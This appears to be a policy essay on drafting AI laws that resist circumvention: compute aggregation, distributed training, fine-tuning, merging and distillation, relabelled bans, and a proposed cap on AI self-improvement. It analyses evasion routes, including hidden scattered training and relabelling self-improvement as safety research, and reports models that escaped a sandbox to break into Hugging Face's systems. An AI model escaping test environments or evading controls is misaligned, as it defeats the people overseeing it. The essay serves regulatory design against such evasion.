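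Someone drafting an AI rule can write a better aggregation rule than the one banks follow. Two deposits need not be connected, but the parts of a training run must exchange weights or updates to produce one model. Annex A can therefore count operations per model instead of per account. If someone continues training a set of weights, their total includes all the operations already used to train it, however long ago that was.

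A law that counts computation by model must still identify who owes the duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a "frontier model". But the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and on a literal reading neither company has used enough. A court might count the original run against the second company, because the rule for counting a model's computation includes earlier training. The companies would answer that the California Legislature could have combined affiliates' computing power, as it combined their revenue in defining a large developer.

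Casper and colleagues avoid this problem by treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They also suggest counting a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the six months before a project began, so that it can't avoid the limit by publishing a half-trained model and then downloading it again as a free resource. But two companies that cooperate without a signed agreement would remain separate, because the partnership must be formal. A drafter can cover them by referring to a shared plan, whether or not it is a contract, although an inspector would then need emails or witnesses to prove that the plan existed.

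Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible where developers rent their computers. They assume fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs. These companies already know who their customers are and how much hardware and network traffic each job uses, and they could report large jobs to a central body without revealing the customer's code or data. The method can miss some computation and still work if it forces a developer to stretch a run that normally takes about 100 days over three years or more, because the result will be out of date by the time it is finished. The main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to share reports. The scheme also depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer, and some developers own their data centres.

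Rahman (2026), a researcher at MIRI, concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit by using chips outside the cloud, in groups that are each too small to require registration. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for the European threshold and $3.8 billion for the Californian one. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller runs, and they are least certain at the top of the range. Rahman adds that the extra expense makes such a project unattractive now, but that tighter rules could change this.

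A good aggregation rule counts a scattered training project as a single run that exceeds the limit, and hiding it is a breach. The remaining problem is finding it. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic or restricting connection speeds. More promising measures are chip registers, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, limits on both the memory and the speed of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. Chip registers are especially useful because scattered training is inefficient and needs more chips, so the purchases are harder to conceal.

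### When a model needs less computation

Supporters of compute limits can argue that such limits are hard to circumvent by training less. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws. A developer who cuts a run from 2 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^24 therefore gets a weaker model, which is the purpose of the limit. On this view, developers can circumvent the limit only by miscounting their computation or hiding it.

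In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the leading AI developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold California had set for the most advanced AI.

This looks like efficiency, and a low total alone is not evidence of gaming the threshold. SB 53 only imposes duties, and according to the statute, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company competing to build the best model would sacrifice a lot by limiting computation to avoid such duties. It would also still have some of them, because one model above the threshold is enough to make its owner a frontier developer.

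Legislators deliberately excluded these models rather than leaving a loophole by accident. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also wrote into the act that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They may not have expected the exclusion to cover so many leading models so soon. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have crossed 10^25 operations, but no known model had crossed 10^26.

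The argument from scaling laws is sound only while training methods stay the same. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 then takes 8 × 10^25 in 2026 and 10^25 in 2029. A limit of 10^26 operations stops covering that ability after one year, even though nobody has circumvented it. The jurist Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warned that a compute threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fit below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Better training methods can also bring models below the threshold without making them less dangerous, even when companies aren't responding to the law.

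An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have adjusted for improvements in training efficiency. It covered any model trained with enough computation to be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A more efficient model from 2026 could have met that test with half the computation. But no known model had used more than 10^26 operations in 2024, so regulators would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed. A drafter who uses this approach should name a real model as the standard and a set of tests for comparing other models with it.

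On 18 November 2026 California released recommendations for strengthening its AI laws, including baseline state standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature applies those standards to every developer, the 10^26 threshold will matter much less, because developers below it will also have duties. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a limit based on what a system does rather than how much computation went into it.

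Lowering the compute threshold in California's AI law would not fix weaknesses in how the law defines a reportable incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires no harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED treats OpenAI's test as one of those evaluations, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill.

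### Limb (a) and its annex

Limb (a) can now cover divided work, and Annex A can supply the method of counting:

> (a) training an AI model without a licence, **whether by one or more developers and in one or more runs**, using more than 10^25 operations as counted under Annex A
>
> **Annex A**
>
> 1. The total covers every integer and floating-point operation used to develop the model, including pretraining, reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic data, and abandoned runs. It excludes customers' use of the finished model.
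> 2. If a developer enlarges a model or continues its training, the operations already used on that model count toward the total.
> 3. Companies under common control, or acting on a shared plan, count as one developer. Training that passes on weights or combines updates counts as one run, whatever accounts or sites it uses.
> 4. A developer may deduct operations if it proves that they served only to reduce risks and did not improve the model's abilities.
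> 5. A developer must obtain the licence before it begins any stage that it expects to take the total above the limit, and must keep an itemised account of operations. If it relies on an estimate, the upper end counts.

The developer with 1.1 × 10^25 operations now needs a licence before reinforcement learning starts, even if a sister company runs that stage. The numerical limit will still become outdated, so the treaty also needs a quick way to change it.

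Paragraph 2 is stricter than the principles of Casper and colleagues, which would not count the computation used to train a free model that the developer got from someone else. Under those principles, a developer could download a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, add 5 × 10^24 more and report only the 5 × 10^24. Paragraph 2 prevents that, but read literally, it also requires a student to get a licence to train a downloaded model for an afternoon if that model is already above the limit.

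## Covering fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Annex A covers too many derivative models (models made from another by fine-tuning, merging or distillation), as the example of the student who needs a licence for an afternoon's work shows. It also misses others that it should cover, because it adds earlier computation to a model's total only if a developer enlarges the earlier model or keeps training it, and there are other ways to pass on a model's abilities.

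### Fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model starts with a copy of its weights, so the new model starts with all its parent's capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the extra training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a parent trained with 10^25 operations, 0.01% is 10^21, which a single H100 could perform in about twelve days.

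Fine-tuning usually adapts a model's general abilities without adding much to them, but even a small amount can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a method that greatly improved results on some tasks using 0.1 to 1% of the original computation.

Fine-tuning is fairly easy to trace. The weights of a lightly fine-tuned model stay close to those of its parent, so an inspector who has both files can usually establish that the two models are related by comparing them.

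### Merging

To merge two models, a developer combines their weights, for instance by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. This generally works only if both models descend from the same parent. If one has been fine-tuned for mathematics and the other for Japanese, the merged model may be good at both. Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, which is negligible compared with 10^25 operations.

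Annex A should define merging as training and count the parent models' operations toward the total. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the annex doesn't apply because merging uses no training data. The annex also has to prevent double counting. Suppose two developers download the same model, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. One adds 10^24 operations and the other 1.5 × 10^24, and a third developer merges the results. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the limit, but this counts the original training twice. The correct total is 6.5 × 10^24.

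An inspector can often recognise a merged model by comparing its weights with those of the suspected parent models, though this is harder if the developer has trained it further after merging.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, without transferring the teacher's weights. The student can differ from the teacher in design and size, and it can learn from several teachers at once.

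Estimates of how much computation distillation saves vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, and another model whose developers used 50 times less. They settle on a saving of "up to" ten times, partly because some student models are about a tenth of their teacher's size. This basis is rough because a smaller model isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher.

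Distillation is the hardest of the three to trace. An inspector can't match the student model's weights to the teacher's, and similar answers may only mean that both models learned from the same web pages. Records are better evidence. The teacher's owner may have logs of who queried it and what they asked, and the student model's developer has the training data.

If one company owns both models, it holds all of those records. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that stays below the threshold. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations. The developer then uses 10^24 operations to generate training data with the teacher and 4 × 10^24 to train the student. Annex A counts the operations used to generate the data, so the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The developer would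 leave out the teacher's own training, arguing that it built the teacher for other purposes.

The sample clause requires a licence for the teacher model, because limb (a) applies to training whether or not the developer releases the model. But if the licence forbids the teacher's release on safety grounds, the clause doesn't stop the developer from selling a student model with many of the same abilities.

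### What Californian and European rules cover

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, had a separate category for derivatives. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, a copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", or a copy fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

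The $10 million minimum left a gap in the definition of a derivative. Suppose someone spends $50,000 fine-tuning a covered model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. On a literal reading, the result is not a derivative, because it is not an unmodified copy, the modification was fine-tuning, and the work cost less than $10 million. The legislators probably wanted to spare small businesses, as the same figure does in the definition of a developer. But the duties for a derivative fell mainly on the original developer, so the minimum for derivatives mostly spared large companies. They would still have had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, when they tested the original model.

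Distilled models were also outside the definition. Pistillo and Villalobos think its wording on modifications could have included them, but the definition required each kind of derivative to be "a copy" of a covered model, and a student model with new weights is hard to describe as a copy.

SB 53 has no such category. It counts later modifications toward a model's compute total and, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires frontier developers to publish a report before deploying a substantially modified frontier model. This works for fine-tuning but does little about distillation, because training the teacher model does not modify the student model.

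The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address when someone who modifies another company's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. This happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model, and the duties are limited to the modification. Someone whose modification uses less than that is normally just a user of the other company's model.

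### One third and 15 per cent

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold for fine-tuning. They would add the computation used for fine-tuning to a model's total only if it exceeds 15% of the computation already used, so that regulators could ignore routine fine-tuning.

The 15% comes from a scaling law. In the experiments they rely on, a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. The error also varied by about 1% by chance, so they treat a drop of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement. A 2% drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

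This is the smallest improvement that a researcher could reliably detect, not the smallest dangerous one. The calculation also assumes further ordinary training, whereas fine-tuning on a few well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour much more for the same computation.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and a second company trains it further:

| Operations added | Share of the original | Simple sum | Total under the 15% rule | Is the second company a provider under the one-third rule? |
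|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10^24 | 6% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.02 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 28% | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | No |
| 3.5 × 10^24 | 39% | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

With 2.5 × 10^24 added operations, the model is above 10^25 but the second company is not a provider. These results are consistent because the two rules have different purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos use 15% to decide which computation counts toward a model's total, and the Commission uses one third to decide who owes the duties. But if a regulator applied both rules mechanically, nobody would clearly be responsible for a model above the threshold, because the first developer never trained a model that large and the second company didn't add enough computation to become a provider. The Commission describes its fraction as indicative, so it has some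 room to treat the second company as a provider.

Percentages have three other weaknesses. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the training computation of the model they receive, the total more than doubles (1.3³ is about 2.2), but none of them has added a third. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by adding up successive rounds of fine-tuning. A percentage also permits more extra training the larger the parent model is. One third of 10^26 operations is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the European threshold for an entire model. Finally, neither percentage works against merging, because merging takes almost no computation.

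For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules. The first would cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the teacher is unreleased. The second would lower the threshold for student models to reflect the computation that distillation saves, so a threshold of 10^25 operations could fall to 10^24. With those thresholds, only the first rule would cover a student trained with 5 × 10^23 operations from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25, and only the second would cover a student trained with 2 × 10^24 from a teacher trained with 9 × 10^24.

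The first proposal suits a prohibition better. A regulator can check whether a teacher model exceeded a limit if it has the developer's records, whereas the saving from distillation is a disputed estimate that varies by project. The drawback is that the proposal doesn't cover students of a teacher just under the limit, but it doesn't cover that teacher either, and the teacher is usually more capable.

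### The distillation disputes of 2026

American AI developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission during much of 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the company attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as its own model's work and saved some of them for training.

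On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three US security agencies had made similar accusations in a joint notice on 8 September.

The accused companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Its commerce ministry had already answered a White House accusation in July that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. It said the Americans had no evidence and applied a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce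 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific answer to the July accusation. He pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a short final stage of fine-tuning on them, or distillation from older American models.

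Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Such records can show who sent the requests, but not how much the answers improved the finished model. Examining the finished model may not show whether it was trained on another company's outputs, either. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The companies making these accusations also compete with those they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect most of the logs.

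A drafter should be careful about borrowing definitions from this dispute. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method and objects to covert, large-scale distillation without authorisation. That distinction protects a company's product, but a prohibition on dangerous models needs a different one, because a test based on authorisation would not cover a developer that distils its own unreleased teacher model.

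### Harmless descendants

The main objection to a rule based on descent is that it would cover a huge number of harmless models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face. A shop might distil a large model into a tiny one that only sorts customers' emails. It would be absurd to require a licence for the tiny model because of what the large one can do. The rule could also extend to almost every new model, since the web now contains so much machine-written text that almost any new model learns from some of it.

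A drafter can meet most of this objection by combining descent with a capability test. A student model of a teacher above the limit would need a licence unless tests showed it lacked the dangerous abilities the regulator was worried about. The email sorter would pass easily. The regulator could also presume that student models below a published size are harmless, so their developers wouldn't have to test them.

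Descent matters even if the tests are good enough to clear a model, because regulators can't test every model thoroughly and can use descent to decide which small ones to focus on. Descent also justifies making the developer prove that the model is safe.

A developer should not be able to prove that a distilled model lacks dangerous abilities just by showing that its training data was harmless. Anthropic reports that in its research, distillation helped a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects. It adds that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. Testers therefore have to examine the student model itself, and they should also try fine-tuning it, because a buyer could do the same.

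Before training a model, a developer can estimate how much computation it will take but can't test its abilities. For a student model below the computation limit, it therefore makes sense to apply controls after training, before anyone uses or releases it.

### Changes to Annex A

These changes replace paragraph 2 of the annex and add two paragraphs:

> 2. **Merging models counts as training.** If a developer enlarges, **merges** or continues to train existing models, the operations already used on them count toward the total. **Operations that merged models have in common count once.**
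>
> 6. **A person may modify a licensed model without a new licence if all modifications since the licence, by anyone, use less than 15 per cent of the operations that the licence covers, and none removes a safeguard that the licence requires.**
>
> 7. **If a developer trains a model on outputs that it knows, or should know, someone collected from a model above the limit, released or not, it must obtain a licence before using or releasing the new model, whatever the total. It needs no licence if the licensing authority's tests show that the new model lacks dangerous abilities. This paragraph also applies to outputs of a model that itself needed a licence under this paragraph.**

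Unlike Pistillo and Villalobos, paragraph 6 applies the 15% figure only to models that already have a licence, so a developer can't use it to take an unlicensed model from 9 × 10^24 operations to 1.02 × 10^25. Paragraph 7 includes the words "should know" because resellers offer saved conversations with leading models, which a developer could otherwise buy without asking where they came from.

The student with the downloaded model can now work without applying for anything, as long as someone has licensed the model and earlier users haven't used up the 15%. A model from a state outside the treaty may have no licence. The student's government could then test it and license it once for everyone who wants to modify it, which is more practical than asking each of them to apply.

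## Judging tasks that are split up or renamed

Annex A adds up operations, so it can deal with a divided training run. Limb (b) of the sample clause forbids deploying an AI system to design its successor without human approval, and design work is harder to add up than operations. Suppose a developer divides the design among three companies, and each uses an AI system for its own part. The three systems can together design a successor that none of them designs alone, so an inspector who examines each system separately will miss it.

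### Treating the parts as one

A drafter can tell inspectors to treat the parts as one task if the parts are connected in a specified way. Other areas of law use four tests for such a connection.

| Test | The parts count as one if | Wrongly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | One owner controls everyone who does the work | Sister companies with unrelated projects | Independent companies that cooperate |
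| Common purpose | The participants share a plan | Volunteers on an open project who share an aim but not a plan, if the drafter defines "plan" loosely | A supplier who doesn't know what its part is for |
| Closeness in time | The work falls within a fixed period | Unrelated work done in the same year | A developer that waits for the period to end |
| Combined effect | Together, the parts produce the forbidden result | A university whose published method someone else uses | Work that nobody has yet put together |

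Common control is the easiest to check, because companies keep records of who owns them, but it is also easy to escape. Under American sanctions law, a company is blocked if sanctioned people own 50% or more of it, so a sanctioned owner can sell down to 49% and keep running the company.

British takeover rules group investors by common purpose. An investor whose stake reaches 30% of a listed company must usually offer to buy the rest, and investors who "act in concert" count as one. The rule covers people with no common owner but, like the "shared plan" in Annex A, requires evidence of an understanding between them.

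EU merger rules rely partly on time, as the American rule on cash deposits does. If the same parties make several deals within two years, regulators treat the deals as a single merger. A buyer can avoid this by waiting more than two years, but AI developers are less likely to wait out a similar rule, since a two-year-old design is usually obsolete.

The clearest case for looking at combined effect is a 1999 ruling against Ireland by the EU's Court of Justice. Ireland required an environmental assessment only for peat extraction on 50 hectares or more. No peat project had been assessed, although many small ones were together destroying the bogs. The Court held that a government may not set a threshold that ignores cumulative effects.

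A test based on combined effect comes closest to addressing the concern behind limb (b), but on its own it would hold people responsible for what strangers do with their work. A better rule requires a combined effect and either common control or a shared plan. The burden of proof can then depend on timing. If two companies exchange unpublished work on the same model within a year, an inspector could presume that they share a plan unless they prove otherwise.

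Under this rule, the three companies' work counts as one design project. Even if one of them honestly believed it was writing ordinary software, the other two still had a plan and need approval. The third company should be liable only if it knew, or should have known, what its part was for.

### Words in the EU's bans

A developer can also leave a task whole and describe it differently. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a good place to look for this because several of its bans depend on a single word or phrase. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the bans.

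One ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. A police force could add one trivial fact to the profile and argue that the prediction is no longer based solely on profiling. The Commission says any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful. The police could instead predict where crimes will happen, which the Commission's guidelines generally place outside the ban. But a prediction about a house with one occupant is in effect a prediction about that person. The Commission accepts that the ban can apply once police turn a score for a place into a score for an individual.

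Police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, except for a few listed purposes such as finding a kidnap victim. Identification from older recordings is regulated but not banned, so police have a reason to add a delay. The legislators expected this and defined "real-time" to include "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", but they did not set a limit in minutes. The guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. That could be three minutes at a station entrance and two hours at a football match. This approach is sensible but harder to apply than a fixed period.

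Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines read both exceptions narrowly. Monitoring employees for stress or burnout isn't a medical use, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer trying to get around the ban has a better chance with the definition of emotion, because the Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The employer could relabel a boredom detector as a fatigue detector, since both would track the eyes and posture. The new label is plausible if the detector is used to prevent accidents among lorry drivers, but not if a manager uses an office worker's scores to set bonuses.

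### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor on similar terms. India said it had kept its promise because it was studying uses such as mining and moving earth.

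The label was more plausible then than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran programmes of peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet one eventually included more than 100. The agreement with Canada did not define "peaceful". Canada had warned India three years before the test that it would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but India never accepted that reading. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said that the device was a bomb.

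A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so asking about its purpose doesn't separate civilian devices from weapons. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore required states without nuclear weapons to promise not to make "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. This didn't bind India, which had not joined the treaty. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and began to require buyers to promise not to use supplies for any nuclear explosive.

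If the forbidden thing has a recognisable form, a drafter can copy the 1968 solution and leave purpose out of the rule. That doesn't work where the same act is acceptable for one purpose and unacceptable for another. Someone then has to judge whether the stated purpose is the real one.

### The whaling judgment

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, had to make that kind of judgment about Japanese whaling. The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". A moratorium has prohibited commercial whaling since the 1980s. In 2005 Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic called JARPA II and sold the meat. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling under another name.

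In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan argued before the International Court of Justice that the whaling convention let the government issuing a permit decide whether a programme was research. The Court accepted that Japan had some discretion, but held that a programme does not become research merely because a government calls it that. The judges asked whether the programme's "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". They did not define science or try to find out what Japanese officials privately wanted. The officials could have other motives, but the research aims had to be enough to justify the programme.

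The Court then accepted several of Japan's points. Killing whales was not unreasonable in itself, because researchers could not get some data, such as the contents of a whale's stomach, as well by other means. Selling the meat did not disqualify the programme either, since the convention allows it. The Court objected to the number of whales.

The earlier programme, JARPA, had aimed for about 400 minke whales a year. Under JARPA II, Japan issued permits for up to 850 minke whales and 50 each of fin and humpback whales, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*. Japan justified the increase with two new aims, monitoring the ecosystem and modelling competition between whale species. But the judges found that the two programmes looked much alike, and that Japan had started the second without waiting for scientists to finish reviewing the first. They also found that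 Japan had not properly explained how it arrived at 850, and had hardly considered whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

They compared the targets with what Japan actually caught:

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850 | 853 in the first season, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

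Japan blamed the shortfall partly on protesters who obstructed its ships and on a fire aboard its factory ship. This explains the low catches, but not why Japan kept its targets and research plan unchanged while saying that the smaller catches still gave useful results. If 103 whales were enough for the research, Japan had not needed to set a target of 850. A model of competition between three species is also hard to build with no humpbacks and almost no fin whales.

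The programme also had no end date. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under it but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. By 12 votes to 4, the Court ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

The dissenters mostly objected to the Court's method. Yusuf (2014), in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, called the reasonableness test "extraneous" because it does not appear in the convention, and argued that reviewing a research plan was the job of the convention's Scientific Committee. Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, thought the Court should have presumed Japan's good faith and should not have replaced scientists' assessment with its own.

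Yusuf's point about expertise has some merit, because judges aren't trained to set sample sizes. But the committee could only comment on permits, and its members had disagreed about Japan's programme for years. Nick Gales, an Australian government scientist who testified for Australia, complained that others on the committee often dismissed criticism as political. The Court also avoided most of the scientific questions, and judges don't need training in biology to notice that a programme has missed its target by 88% and left the target unchanged.

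Japan kept using the label after the judgment. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* reproduces the Court's statement that it expected Japan to take its reasoning into account before granting new permits. In 2015 Japan started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year and withdrew its consent to let the Court hear disputes about research on marine life. It left the convention in 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The reasonableness test made the label harder to use, but Japan could still redesign its programme to fit the test, avoid the judge or leave the treaty. It eventually did the last two, and whether the new programme fit the test is open to dispute.

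### Safety research on a successor

Limb (b) has the same weakness as the whaling convention, because it applies only when a developer deploys a system "to design its successor". A developer can say it deployed the system to study safety and that a better model was a by-product. For example, it could say it is testing whether a new training method makes models more honest, let an AI system design and train a large model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the limit in limb (a), and then sell the model.

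An inspector using the Court's approach would not ask whether the developer sincerely cares about honesty. The useful questions concern the work:

- Could the developer have tested the method on twenty small models? If so, why did it need a large one?
- Did it measure honesty before and after, and compare the result with a model trained in the old way?
- If the experiment failed halfway, did it stop, or did it drop the measurements and finish the model?
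- What did the researchers learn, and did they share it with anyone who could check it?

A developer can sell a model that came out of a real experiment, so the sale doesn't settle whether the work was research, just as the sale of whale meat didn't settle it for whaling.

The developer would answer that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so a small experiment could be falsely reassuring. This is often a good argument, and an inspector should accept it if the developer made it in advance and measured that behaviour. The Court could compare Japan's conduct with a research plan Japan had published before it started. A developer that writes down its aims only after an inspector contacts it can choose aims that fit whatever it did. The drafter should therefore require a plan before the work begins, stating the aims, the methods, the amount of computation and an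 end date.

Even with a plan, some work will make a model both safer and more capable, and comparing means and ends won't separate the two purposes. The 1968 solution is better for such work. If limb (b) covers any AI system that does a substantial part of the design of a more capable model, it applies whether or not the developer calls the work safety research. This wording is very broad, but safety researchers whose work it covers only need approval to continue.

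### California's proposed cap on self-improvement

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor defines as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". On 7 December, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced a bill for this purpose, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to such work, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That article describes the work as AI systems building more capable successors, whereas the same publication's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the bill's target as AI that can improve itself "without human intervention".

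A cap on AI self-improvement covers far less if its legal definition requires an absence of human input. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The evaluation organisation METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Because people still took part in all of this, a cap on successors designed "without human input" would cover none of it, while a cap on AI systems that help to build better ones could cover most of what the company does.

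"Without human input" is also easy to defeat, for the same reason as "solely" in the European ban on crime prediction, because a developer can add one employee who chooses between two designs. A California drafter could borrow the Commission's remedy and count human input only if it is real, substantial and meaningful. The drafter could also define the work by its effect on the pace of progress. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk as models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which applies however many people are involved. The drawback is that a faster compiler or a better chip also accelerates progress. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, finds no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring.

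Becker's bill would also require monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. The San Francisco Focal reports that the state's emergency services office could require developers to spend a minimum percentage on reducing risks. A cap and a minimum would give developers two reasons to call the same work safety research.

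Suppose a developer with 1,000 units of computing power must use at most 20% of it for self-improvement and at least 15% for safety research. It uses 250 units for self-improvement and 100 for safety research, so it fails both requirements. If it relabels 50 units of self-improvement as safety research, the figures become 200 and 150, and it meets both requirements without changing what it does. It could also meet the 20% cap by renting another 250 units to answer customers' questions, because its 250 units of self-improvement would then be exactly 20% of the new total.

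An evaluator could use the whaling questions to check the first of these moves. A simpler rule would count work that serves both purposes toward the cap and make the developer prove any deduction, as Annex A does for training. Some real safety work would then count toward the cap, but the developer could still do it and cut something else. The second move needs a different remedy, such as limiting the total computation used for self-improvement as well as its share.

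The bill would make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. This waiting period is harder to evade by relabelling, because an evaluator can check a date more easily than a purpose. A developer might still describe a new model as an update of an old one, so the legislators need to state how much further training makes a model new.

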